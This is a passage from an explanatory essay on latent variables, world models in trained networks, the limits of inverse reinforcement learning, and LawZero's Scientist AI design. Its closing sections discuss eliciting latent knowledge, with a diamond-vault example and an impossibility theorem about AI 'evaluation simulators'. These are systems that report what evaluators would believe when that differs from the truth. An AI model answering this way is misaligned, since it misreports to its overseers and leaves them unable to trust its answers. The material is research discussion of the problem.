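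Suppose the experimenter first makes everyone smoke, and the agent switches at 0.833 instead of 0.625. This implies that smoking raises the rate of coughing to 40%. If smoking didn't cause coughing, the agent would still switch at 0.625, however strongly the two were correlated.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its average earnings are always within 0.02 of the best possible, it will switch between about 0.61 and 0.64, which implies that 18% to 22% of people have a cough. Richens and Everitt prove that when the agent's losses are small, the errors in the recovered model are at most roughly proportional to those losses.

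But few agents could meet the theorem's main condition, which is to do well after interventions on every relevant variable, including ones that nobody recorded. A network trained on the hospital's records would fail once someone intervened to set the dose, because it would predict worse health from a larger dose. The theorem describes what a robust agent must know, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't identify it. Their condition, like Steinhardt's standard of predicting well under many counterfactual distributions, is hard to check without data from the interventions.

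### Networks that learn board games

In a small artificial world, researchers know the true structure and can check whether a network encodes it. They can also check whether the network uses it, by changing the encoded structure and seeing whether the predictions change. Even if a network passes both checks, other structures may also be consistent with the training data.

Othello is a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip their opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves without giving it the board or the rules. As Richens and Everitt recount, the network encoded the position of the discs in a form that researchers could recover with a linear formula. When researchers edited this internal board, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in the training data, so the network was using the board it had encoded.

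Later results were more mixed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites work that found that the Othello network's model of the game was fragmented. It also warns that reading a network's internal state can make its model of the world seem sound when it is not.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses another game to show that checking whether predicted moves are legal is a weak test. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

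In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several networks on Othello, and more than 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. When the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They concluded that the networks tend to treat positions as alike when they have the same legal moves. But their transformer had probably learned much more about the board than which moves were legal. With some further training, it could tell which player had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer trained only on that task.

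Networks can also produce the same output in very different ways. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw nearly the same picture of a skull. One had evolved on a website where people repeatedly chose the pictures they liked. The researchers trained the other to copy the first network's picture. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth, while similar changes in the trained network distorted unrelated parts of the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured. They studied only a few small networks, each drawing one picture, so we don't know how common fractured representations are in large networks.

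### A map of Manhattan

In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from random routes. All three predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

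The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by the directions from the model trained on random routes. The result included streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. They also tested the models with detours, replacing some of the chosen turns with random legal ones. These are the shares of routes that remained valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 75% |
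|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Varied shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true map. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the model trained on random routes. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect at least 90% of the taxi's visits from the network's internal state. They could also predict the next intersection for 89% of the legal moves they tested.

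The network also used this map to choose turns. Beckmann and colleagues edited the network's internal representation of the taxi's position, moving it to a different intersection next to the destination. For 94% of intersections, the network's next turn was correct for the new position in more than half of the tests.

They traced the network's mistakes to how it stores the map. The network packs thousands of intersections into relatively few dimensions, so their representations overlap. If the taxi is still far from its destination after many turns, which rarely happens in training, the signal for its position weakens and the network can confuse its intersection with another. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The strange map that Vafa and colleagues drew therefore seems to have come largely from errors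 in locating the taxi. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) had already noted that different tests can lead to different conclusions about whether a model has learned the underlying structure.

The other two models did not encode the map well. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on varied shortest routes. The varied-route model had as many weights as the model trained on random routes and learned from 31 million routes, so the kind of route probably mattered more than scale, although the random-route model learned from 91 million. A smaller network trained on random routes encoded the map about as well as the large one and coped better with detours, completing 78% of routes in a harder version of the test, compared with 63% for the large one.

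In the same 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested eight large language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 (2023) solved every puzzle. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test. The low score doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 misunderstood the clues. The taxi network located the taxi correctly in all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, yet it failed a similar test on 94 of them.

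### Orbits and gravity

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of the force between a planet and its star, and searched for a formula that described its answers. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the answers of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

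Orbits alone don't contain enough information for this task. A light planet's path around a heavy star doesn't depend on the planet's mass, but the force on it does, so two planets can follow the same path under different forces. However, Vafa and colleagues supplied two true forces from each test system, which should be enough to set the scale. The missing masses therefore can't explain why the network failed to work out how force changes with distance.

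Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a different result by changing the training. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate codes, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring codes meant neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, and added noise during training to make the network less sensitive to its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and measured how accurately a linear formula could read the force and the shape of the orbit from its internal state:

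| | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force (R²) | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse (R²) | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Error in predicting the orbit | Higher | Lower |

Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a force. Both descriptions fit the data for a single planet and its star, but they would differ if another large planet disturbed the orbit. The network that saw 100 positions predicted better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network that predicts best would therefore mean choosing the one that encoded force less accurately.

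Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need only a planet's current position and velocity. Their success therefore depended partly on knowledge that didn't come from the data. They also showed that the network encoded the force, but not that it used the force.

Data on orbits of different sizes can be more informative than data on a single circular orbit. They can distinguish gravity from a spring-like force, which would give every orbit the same frequency. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a network trained in another way encoded Kepler's relation between an orbit's size and frequency, with an exponent of −1.4991 (the true value is −1.5). But a network could encode this relation without being able to calculate a force.

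Large language models have an advantage over these networks, because their training data include physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of planets in five solar systems and ten true values of the force in each system. They did not tell the models that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor. The models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so this small test is weak evidence about what current models can do.

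## Inferring preferences from behaviour with a wrong model of people

A person's preferences are also a latent variable, because other people see only what the person does. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a method for trying to infer those preferences by searching for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for the behaviour with the highest total reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000, and Russell has proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

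Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how wants produce actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists independently developed closely related methods as a dynamic version of the structural models they use to predict the effects of policies. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where IRL was used to learn travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

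Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. A standard behavioural model is the logistic rule

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B)))

where u_A and u_B are the values of the options to the person, and β is their rationality, meaning how reliably they pick the better one. If β is 1, the gap in value is 1. If β is 2, the gap is 0.5. Both versions fit perfectly, however many of these choices anyone records.

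Assuming the wrong level of randomness is mostly harmless for a single person. It just rescales the reward, so the person's ranking of the options stays the same (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The error matters more when someone compares people. Suppose Ann picks the beach over the cinema 73% of the time, and Ben picks the cinema over the beach equally often. If β is 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben, Ann's preference is twice as strong as Ben's. An observer who assumes β is 1 for both will think the preferences are equally strong.

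### Biases, beliefs and long plans

Steinhardt followed his post on latent variables with one on inverse reinforcement learning, written with Owain Evans. They describe several ways a wrong model of behaviour can fit someone's actions but lead to wrong conclusions about their values.

One way to get the model of people wrong is to leave out a bias. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, since waiting gains nothing. Suppose that finishing has a value of 3 to Alice, the work has a value of −1, and she gives half weight to everything after today. Working today is then worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 to her, while planning to work tomorrow is worth half of 3 − 1, which is 1. She waits, and makes the same calculation each day until the last, when she can no longer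 wait and does the work.

Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on a similar example, using a model in which Alice was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, the model gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the task. When she did it, that probability fell only to about its starting value, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second model, which allowed for this kind of bias, never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

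Another mistake is to misjudge what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has closed, and the observer assumes they knew it was closed, IRL will infer that they wanted a walk. The person may also know something that the records leave out. A doctor may withhold a drug because of something visible at the bedside, and seem from the records to care little about the patient's recovery. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn that such gaps can make the learned rewards misleading, and use intensive care data to test a method for estimating how much information might be missing.

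Long-term plans are hard to infer from short records of behaviour. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but a few small errors about how the plan works would make it less accurate than the first model. Most available data would not include day 100 anyway, because internet companies tend to have short records of many people. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the true explanation should also predict details, such as how a student studies. But they note that simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models based on grammar, although linguists had good reasons to expect the opposite.

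### Why simplicity doesn't separate wants from biases

In the example with A and B, β could also be negative. If β is −1, the gap in value is −1, so the person prefers B but usually picks A. This explanation seems implausible, but it fits the choices exactly as well as the other two.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that favouring simple explanations isn't enough to rule out wrong accounts of a person's preferences that still fit their behaviour. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows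 what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any correct explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Three absurd explanations need hardly anything more:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces their behaviour whatever the reward.
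- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly irrational.

A realistic explanation probably has to be longer, because it includes details that the behaviour alone doesn't determine. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer, but they don't prove it.

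Suppose the true explanation of someone's behaviour is a reward and a planner that seeks the highest reward. If we reverse the reward and make the planner seek the lowest reward instead, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. So we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its exact opposite.

People can still know what others want, and they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. An IRL system would need such assumptions too.

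### Which mistakes are harmless

A behavioural model doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. Let R* be the person's true reward function, g the process by which they really turn rewards into behaviour, and f the process that the IRL system assumes. With unlimited data, the system finds a reward R that fits the behaviour exactly:

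f(R) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to the error if every R that satisfies this equation is close enough to R*. Skalse and Abate also require that f would lead to an R close enough to R* if f were correct, and that f can reproduce any behaviour g might generate.

They use two standards for "close enough". The weaker one requires R and R* to have the same best policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. The stricter one requires R and R* to rank all policies in the same order.

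| Assumed model | Errors tolerated under the weaker standard | Under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal: always takes a best action | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational: takes better actions more often, by a formula like the logistic rule | Any, if every action is possible and the best ones are the most common | Wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy: seeks reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably | Wrong size of bonus, and some others | Wrong size of bonus only |

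Suppose someone values three snacks at 3, 1 and 0, and takes their favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The Boltzmann model identifies the favourite correctly but assigns the other two equal value. That is good enough for an assistant that only has to fetch the favourite, but if the favourite has run out, the assistant has no basis for choosing between the other two. Alice's case is worse, because on most days her most common action isn't the best one for her.

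### Small errors in the discount rate or the environment

With any of these models, the inferred preferences can be wrong if the discount rate or the description of the environment is wrong. The discount rate γ is the weight a person gives to a reward one step later, compared with the same reward now.

Suppose someone can go straight home or take a detour with reward a at the first step and b at the second. Their choice depends only on the total a + γb, where γ is their discount factor. Their real γ is 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91, and their behaviour shows that the detour is worth 1 more to them than going straight home. The observer can fit this perfectly with a = 1 and b = 0, or with a = −181 and b = 200. At the real γ, the first pair still makes the detour worth 1 more than going straight home, but the second makes it worth 1 less. If the observer had assumed 0.90, every pair that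 fitted would have made the detour worth 1 more.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward, as Skalse and Abate had expected it would in 2023. The paper measures the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated. In any environment where actions have consequences, even a tiny error in the discount rate can lead to a distance of about 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. This applies to almost any model with ordinary discounting, and published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

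The same is true of errors about the environment. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that someone who steps to the right has a 1/3 chance of landing directly to the right and a 1/3 chance of landing on each of the two diagonals. They dislike landing directly to the right (−1) but like both diagonals (+2 each), so they step right for an average reward of 1. An observer who thinks the floor is dry will infer that they like landing directly to the right. On a dry floor, an assistant with this belief would take them directly to the right, where they don't want to go.

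These are worst cases, and they can depend on strange rewards. In the detour example, if b is between −10 and 10, the error in γ changes the value of the detour by at most 0.1, too little to reverse the preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problem, as long as the true reward is still included. But an error in γ matters more for distant rewards. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37 if γ is 0.99 and 0.13 if it is 0.98, so an observer with the wrong γ can misinterpret long plans even when the rewards are ordinary.

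Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also find that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if an adversary chooses the biases. They are more hopeful, however, because under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model, so improving the model is worthwhile.

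The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that the choice of model matters a lot. When IRL used the correct model of a simulated person's bias, the bias sometimes hindered inference and sometimes helped it. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one case, a simulated person who could see only four steps ahead went to a small reward nearby, and IRL using the Boltzmann model inferred that a larger reward further away couldn't be much better.

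### Assumptions, questions and experiments

We can make progress by adding assumptions about people. If we assume that people get what they want more often than chance would allow, β must be positive, and the person who picks A 73% of the time prefers A, though we still don't know how strongly. More detailed assumptions are harder to agree on. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

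An observer can also ask people what they want. Alice could say that she cares about her paper. But the observer still has to assume that what people say reflects what they want, and answers about values can change with the order of the questions. Statements are probably most useful where their errors differ from those in behaviour. For example, Alice's procrastination makes her seem not to care about her paper, but it needn't affect what she says.

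Experiments can separate explanations that ordinary records can't. An observer could tell the person that the café is closed and see whether they still go for a walk. The observer could also offer Alice a binding early deadline, which a fully rational person would have no reason to accept. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues for experiments with people who use AI systems, because a biased user in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, since an experiment only reveals more behaviour. If Alice accepts the deadline, we can infer something about what she wants only if we assume that she didn't accept it by mistake.

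Researchers can also learn the biases first, from tasks where they know the person's goal. Suppose the person from before values A and B at unknown dollar amounts. In a separate test, this person chooses the larger of two payments that differ by $1 about 88% of the time. Under the logistic rule their β is 2, so the gap between A and B is worth 50 cents. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that learned the behavioural model from known rewards and behaviour. The method assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, but someone may be more careful in a paid test than when choosing lunch.

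Looking at how a person decides could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. Her reasoning differs between the two cases, though her action does not. To use that difference to infer what she wants, an observer would have to know what the processes in her brain represent.

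### Pedestrians and drivers

A recent test on human data added a more realistic assumption about planning. Standard IRL assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built a model in which people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and the number varies with the situation. They fitted it to 52 people playing a game about crossing a road and 47 playing one about overtaking on a highway. These are the shares of actions that each method predicted correctly in episodes left out of the fitting:

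| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 55% | 63% |
| IRL with limited foresight | 65% | 72% |
| Imitation, with no reward function | 69% | 79% |

The new assumption clearly improved the predictions, but the most accurate method did not estimate what anyone wanted. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time to a collision did equally well. Anyone who chose a method by its predictive accuracy would therefore have no estimate of people's preferences.

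Although the predictions improved, the inferred rewards changed only modestly. The rewards from the two IRL methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the overtaking game. Repeated runs of the same method agreed about as closely, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for overtaking. This is reassuring about the assumption on which the two methods differ, but it doesn't test the assumptions they share.

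Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire answers, which are evidence from outside the game. In the crossing game, people whose foresight varied less between situations tended to be more anxious (a correlation of −0.30, p = 0.033), but the correlation fell to −0.23 (p = 0.108) after the researchers adjusted for how well people had played. More impulsive people changed their foresight more when a vehicle was near, but this relationship was significant only in the overtaking game (p = 0.003), not in the crossing game (p = 0.080). The estimates of this change in the overtaking game also varied a lot between training runs, so the questionnaires only weakly support the idea that the model measures how far ahead people really look.

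## AI systems built to answer questions about unobserved facts

Suppose three bloggers each label thousands of claims as true or false, and half of the claims are true. The bloggers always agree because they all copy the same author, who judges 80% of claims correctly. An AI system has to work out which claims are true using only the bloggers' labels.

A standard model for this task treats the truth of each claim as a latent variable and assumes that the bloggers make mistakes independently, like the simplest model of diagnostic tests without a gold standard. If each blogger were right 99% of the time, they would disagree on about 30 claims in every 1,000. They never disagree, so the best-fitting accuracy is 100%. With that setting, the model reproduces the labels exactly: all three bloggers answer "true" for half of the claims and "false" for the other half. (An accuracy of 0% would fit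 equally well, but most analysts would rule it out.)

The model therefore assigns a probability of 100% to its answer on every claim, but one in five of those answers is wrong. A Bayesian version that starts with every accuracy from 50% to 100% equally probable is almost as overconfident. After 1,000 claims, it puts the chance that a unanimous label is wrong at about one in a billion, and more labels lower that estimate further.

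The developers can expose the error quickly by checking some claims directly. If they check 20 at random, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake, which would rule out infallible bloggers. With 100 checks, they can estimate the bloggers' accuracy at 80%, give or take 8 percentage points. They can also tell that the bloggers aren't independent, because independent bloggers with 80% accuracy would disagree on 48% of claims.

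The checked claims have to be representative of all the claims, though. Suppose the developers can check only the easiest third, and the author got all of those right. The author's accuracy on the rest is then only 70%, but however many easy claims the developers check, the results will support the model in which bloggers are infallible.

### Recording who said what

LawZero, a nonprofit organisation in Montreal, is trying to build an AI system that doesn't take people's claims at face value. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero calls its design the Scientist AI. The main component is a Predictor, which takes a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that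 it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. An ordinary language model instead calculates how likely each word is to come next.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes software that would convert every record into one of two forms before the Predictor is trained. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems would become factual statements. Almost everything else would become a report of who said what, with its source and date. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if someone flooded the internet with text claiming that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on this text would tend to repeat the claim, but the Predictor would learn only that many people had made it.

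During training, a component called the Explainer proposes latent variables that could account for each record. If the record is that someone asserted a claim, one of these variables must be "the claim is true". The Predictor then assigns this variable a probability, and training adjusts the probability according to how well it helps explain the records. The Predictor can therefore learn about the truth of claims that nobody has checked.

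The target of training is the Bayesian posterior,

P(y | x, D)

where y is the statement, x is any context supplied with the question, and D is the whole dataset. The posterior starts from a broad prior over causal models of the world, which might favour models with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, and not on what users want to hear or what would happen if they heard it.

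### Why "true" should mean true

A latent variable labelled "the claim is true" could end up representing something else, such as "most people accept the claim". Bengio and colleagues give two related reasons to expect that it won't.

One of these is called semantic anchoring. The same words name a fact and appear in people's claims about it, so one variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and statements by many authors. A variable with a different meaning might fit some of these records, but it would fail to fit others or need a longer description.

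The other reason is an assumption that, with enough data, the causal models with the highest posterior probability will usually give facts a central role. People's beliefs generally have causes in the world. For example, the single fact that a compound has a certain property can explain what chemists in many countries write about it. A model without that fact would have to explain each statement separately.

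This is a version of the argument that compression favours true causes. Bengio and colleagues describe both reasons as premises that researchers should test on a working system, and don't claim to have proved the argument. One suggested test compares answers to "the claim is true" and "someone asserted the claim". Others check whether answers stay the same after paraphrase or translation.

The paper reports no experiments, and it specifies what the sorting software must do but does not give a finished algorithm. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way and that they were evaluating each component at increasing scales. We therefore have to judge the design mainly by the arguments for it.

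### Would the Predictor detect the copying?

Recording who said what would help show whether the three bloggers copied one another. Suppose that each claim has two equally natural wordings, and all three bloggers always choose the same one. Three independent writers would match on a given claim only a quarter of the time. The chance of their matching on 20 claims in a row is about one in a trillion, so the posterior would strongly favour copying.

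Wording and dates don't show how accurate the original author is. An author who is always right and one who is right 80% of the time could produce the same labels, so the odds between these two explanations depend on the prior. Suppose the prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its description, and "always right" takes ten fewer bits to describe than "right 80% of the time". The odds are then 1,024 to one in favour of "always right", and more labels won't change them. Averaging over both explanations gives a 99.98% probability that the author is right about any given claim.

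Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the Scientist AI "averages across both possibilities". Averaging is better than choosing one theory, but the average can still be badly wrong if the prior gives the true theory very little weight.

Semantic anchoring could correct the error if the author's mistakes were inconsistent. If the author also judged the opposite of each claim, with an independent 20% chance of a mistake, the two judgements would contradict each other 32% of the time. That would rule out an author who is always right. But someone who reasons from a coherent but false theory may never contradict themselves. Similarly, Krestnikov's language models showed no general preference for correct solutions when the wrong ones followed a consistent rule.

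Direct measurements would also correct it. A single measurement that contradicted the author would rule out the hypothesis that the author is always right, and further measurements would move the probability towards 80%. The Predictor might still give wrong answers about claims that nobody can check if the author was less accurate on those.

The design benefits from broad training data. In the hospital example, a system trained on medical guidelines as well as the records might learn that doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, and so give weight to the correct explanation, that the drug helps. The guidelines alone wouldn't show how much the drug helps.

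In a talk about the design, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) accepted that the meaning of a latent variable might drift. Bengio had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested testing whether the variables' meanings matched those an ordinary language model would give. Such a test could catch a variable that had come to mean something bizarre, but it would be less likely to catch one that had come to mean "what people usually say", because ordinary language models learn from what people say.

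### What the safety bound covers

Bengio and colleagues write that an honest posterior can be mistaken "under misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior". Their argument assumes that the system considers at least one correct causal model. They defend this assumption on the grounds that natural language, mathematics and computer code can express every known scientific model. But being able to express the right model isn't enough. The system in the bloggers example could express "right 80% of the time" but gave that explanation a probability of less than 0.1%.

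The paper's definition of caution has the same limitation. It counts an answer as overconfident only if the Predictor is nearly certain when the posterior is not, so an answer passes if both are nearly certain and wrong.

Before releasing an answer, the system would use the Predictor as a guardrail to estimate whether doing so would make a specified harm more likely. If the estimated increase is too large, the system gives no prediction. The main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of the harm by more than a chosen amount even with the guardrail in place. It proves that

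probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of randomly initialised Predictors with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge about 100 messages to each of them. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance, the probability of making them all would be 10^−20,000. They present this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors can have a common cause, as the bloggers' mistakes do, so the real probability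 could be far higher. They argue that C should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it doesn't directly push the Predictor towards harmful ones. Neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice.

The theorem doesn't cover misuse, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also defines danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. Suppose the bloggers' claims are about which chemical mixtures are safe to handle. A Predictor that matched the overconfident posterior would repeat their advice, although a fifth of the mixtures they call safe are dangerous. The Predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem, because the posterior gives the harm almost no probability. Bengio and colleagues accept that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

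### Honest reporters and evaluation simulators

An AI system that represents the truth internally may still not report it in its answers. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. They imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault that its owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, so the owners still see a diamond, even though the AI may have predicted the theft in detail.

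The owners want to train the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?" They can reward correct answers only in cases where they know what happened. Two different systems could earn a perfect score in those cases. One is an honest reporter, which answers from its own model of the vault. The other answers with its prediction of what a person looking at the camera feed would conclude. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when the owners most need the truth.

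Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call the second system an evaluation simulator. Their example is an AI that checks computer code. Human engineers label the training examples, which are all simple enough for them to judge correctly, so an honest reporter and an evaluation simulator will agree on every one. When code has a bug too subtle for the engineers to notice, the honest reporter will call it incorrect, but the simulator will call it correct.

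The problem is worse if the evaluators make predictable mistakes during training. Suppose they grade answers by looking them up on the three blogs. An AI that knew the truth about every claim and reported it would score 80%, while one that predicted what the blogs say would score 100%, so training would favour the second AI. Random mistakes are less harmful. If the evaluators mismarked a random 20% of answers, nobody could predict which ones, so reporting the truth would still earn the highest score on average.

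### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove formal versions of these observations. They represent an AI's beliefs as a causal model, and call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under that model, given what the AI observes. They call a system robustly capable on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected score in each one.

The first result is that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn to predict them, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. This holds for almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the circumstances and the answer doesn't change the facts that determine its score.

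The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If training does not favour some systems over others when all are robustly capable on the training situations, it may produce the simulator, which aims to give the evaluator's answer. The proof compares this goal with that of giving the true answer. The same behaviour is best for both goals in training, so a system could have learned either one. A system that aims to give the evaluator's answer will repeat the evaluator's mistakes outside training.

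This doesn't mean that training will produce a simulator, or even that it probably will. The theorem rules out certainty, and only under certain premises:

| Premise | What would escape it |
|---|---|
| Feedback depends only on the AI's behaviour | Feedback based on the network's internal state |
| Training is indifferent between systems with perfect scores | A training method that reliably favours honest reporters |
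| The evaluator would make mistakes outside the training situations | An evaluator who is right everywhere, or training that includes the situations where mistakes occur |

Making an AI more capable doesn't ensure honest answers, because a system that simulates its evaluators' judgments can model the world as accurately as one that reports honestly. Friedl and colleagues rely on Richens and Everitt's proof that a robust agent must have learned how its environment works. The difficulty is getting the system to report what it has learned.

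Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of them. A real system might have concepts that people lack, which would make it harder even to define an honest answer.

They state that their results apply to systems like the Scientist AI. In theory, the second premise does not hold for that design, because Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that only the exact posterior can minimise, including its answers about latent variables, so no other answers would score as well. But nobody can calculate the posterior for a model of the whole world. A practical objective would have to rely on recorded statements and on consistency between answers. If an honest Predictor and one that reported popular opinion did equally well on both, the second premise would hold.

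Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly solves ELK. The Explainer has to state its latent variables in ordinary language that people can inspect, but a network could also contain information that is never stated. Bengio argued in the talk that a partial solution is enough for safety because, with enough data and computing power, people could trust the system's confident statements even if it left out some of what it had learned. The bloggers example contradicts a broad reading of this claim, because a system with limited evidence can accurately report a confident conclusion that is wrong.

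### Looking for truth inside the network

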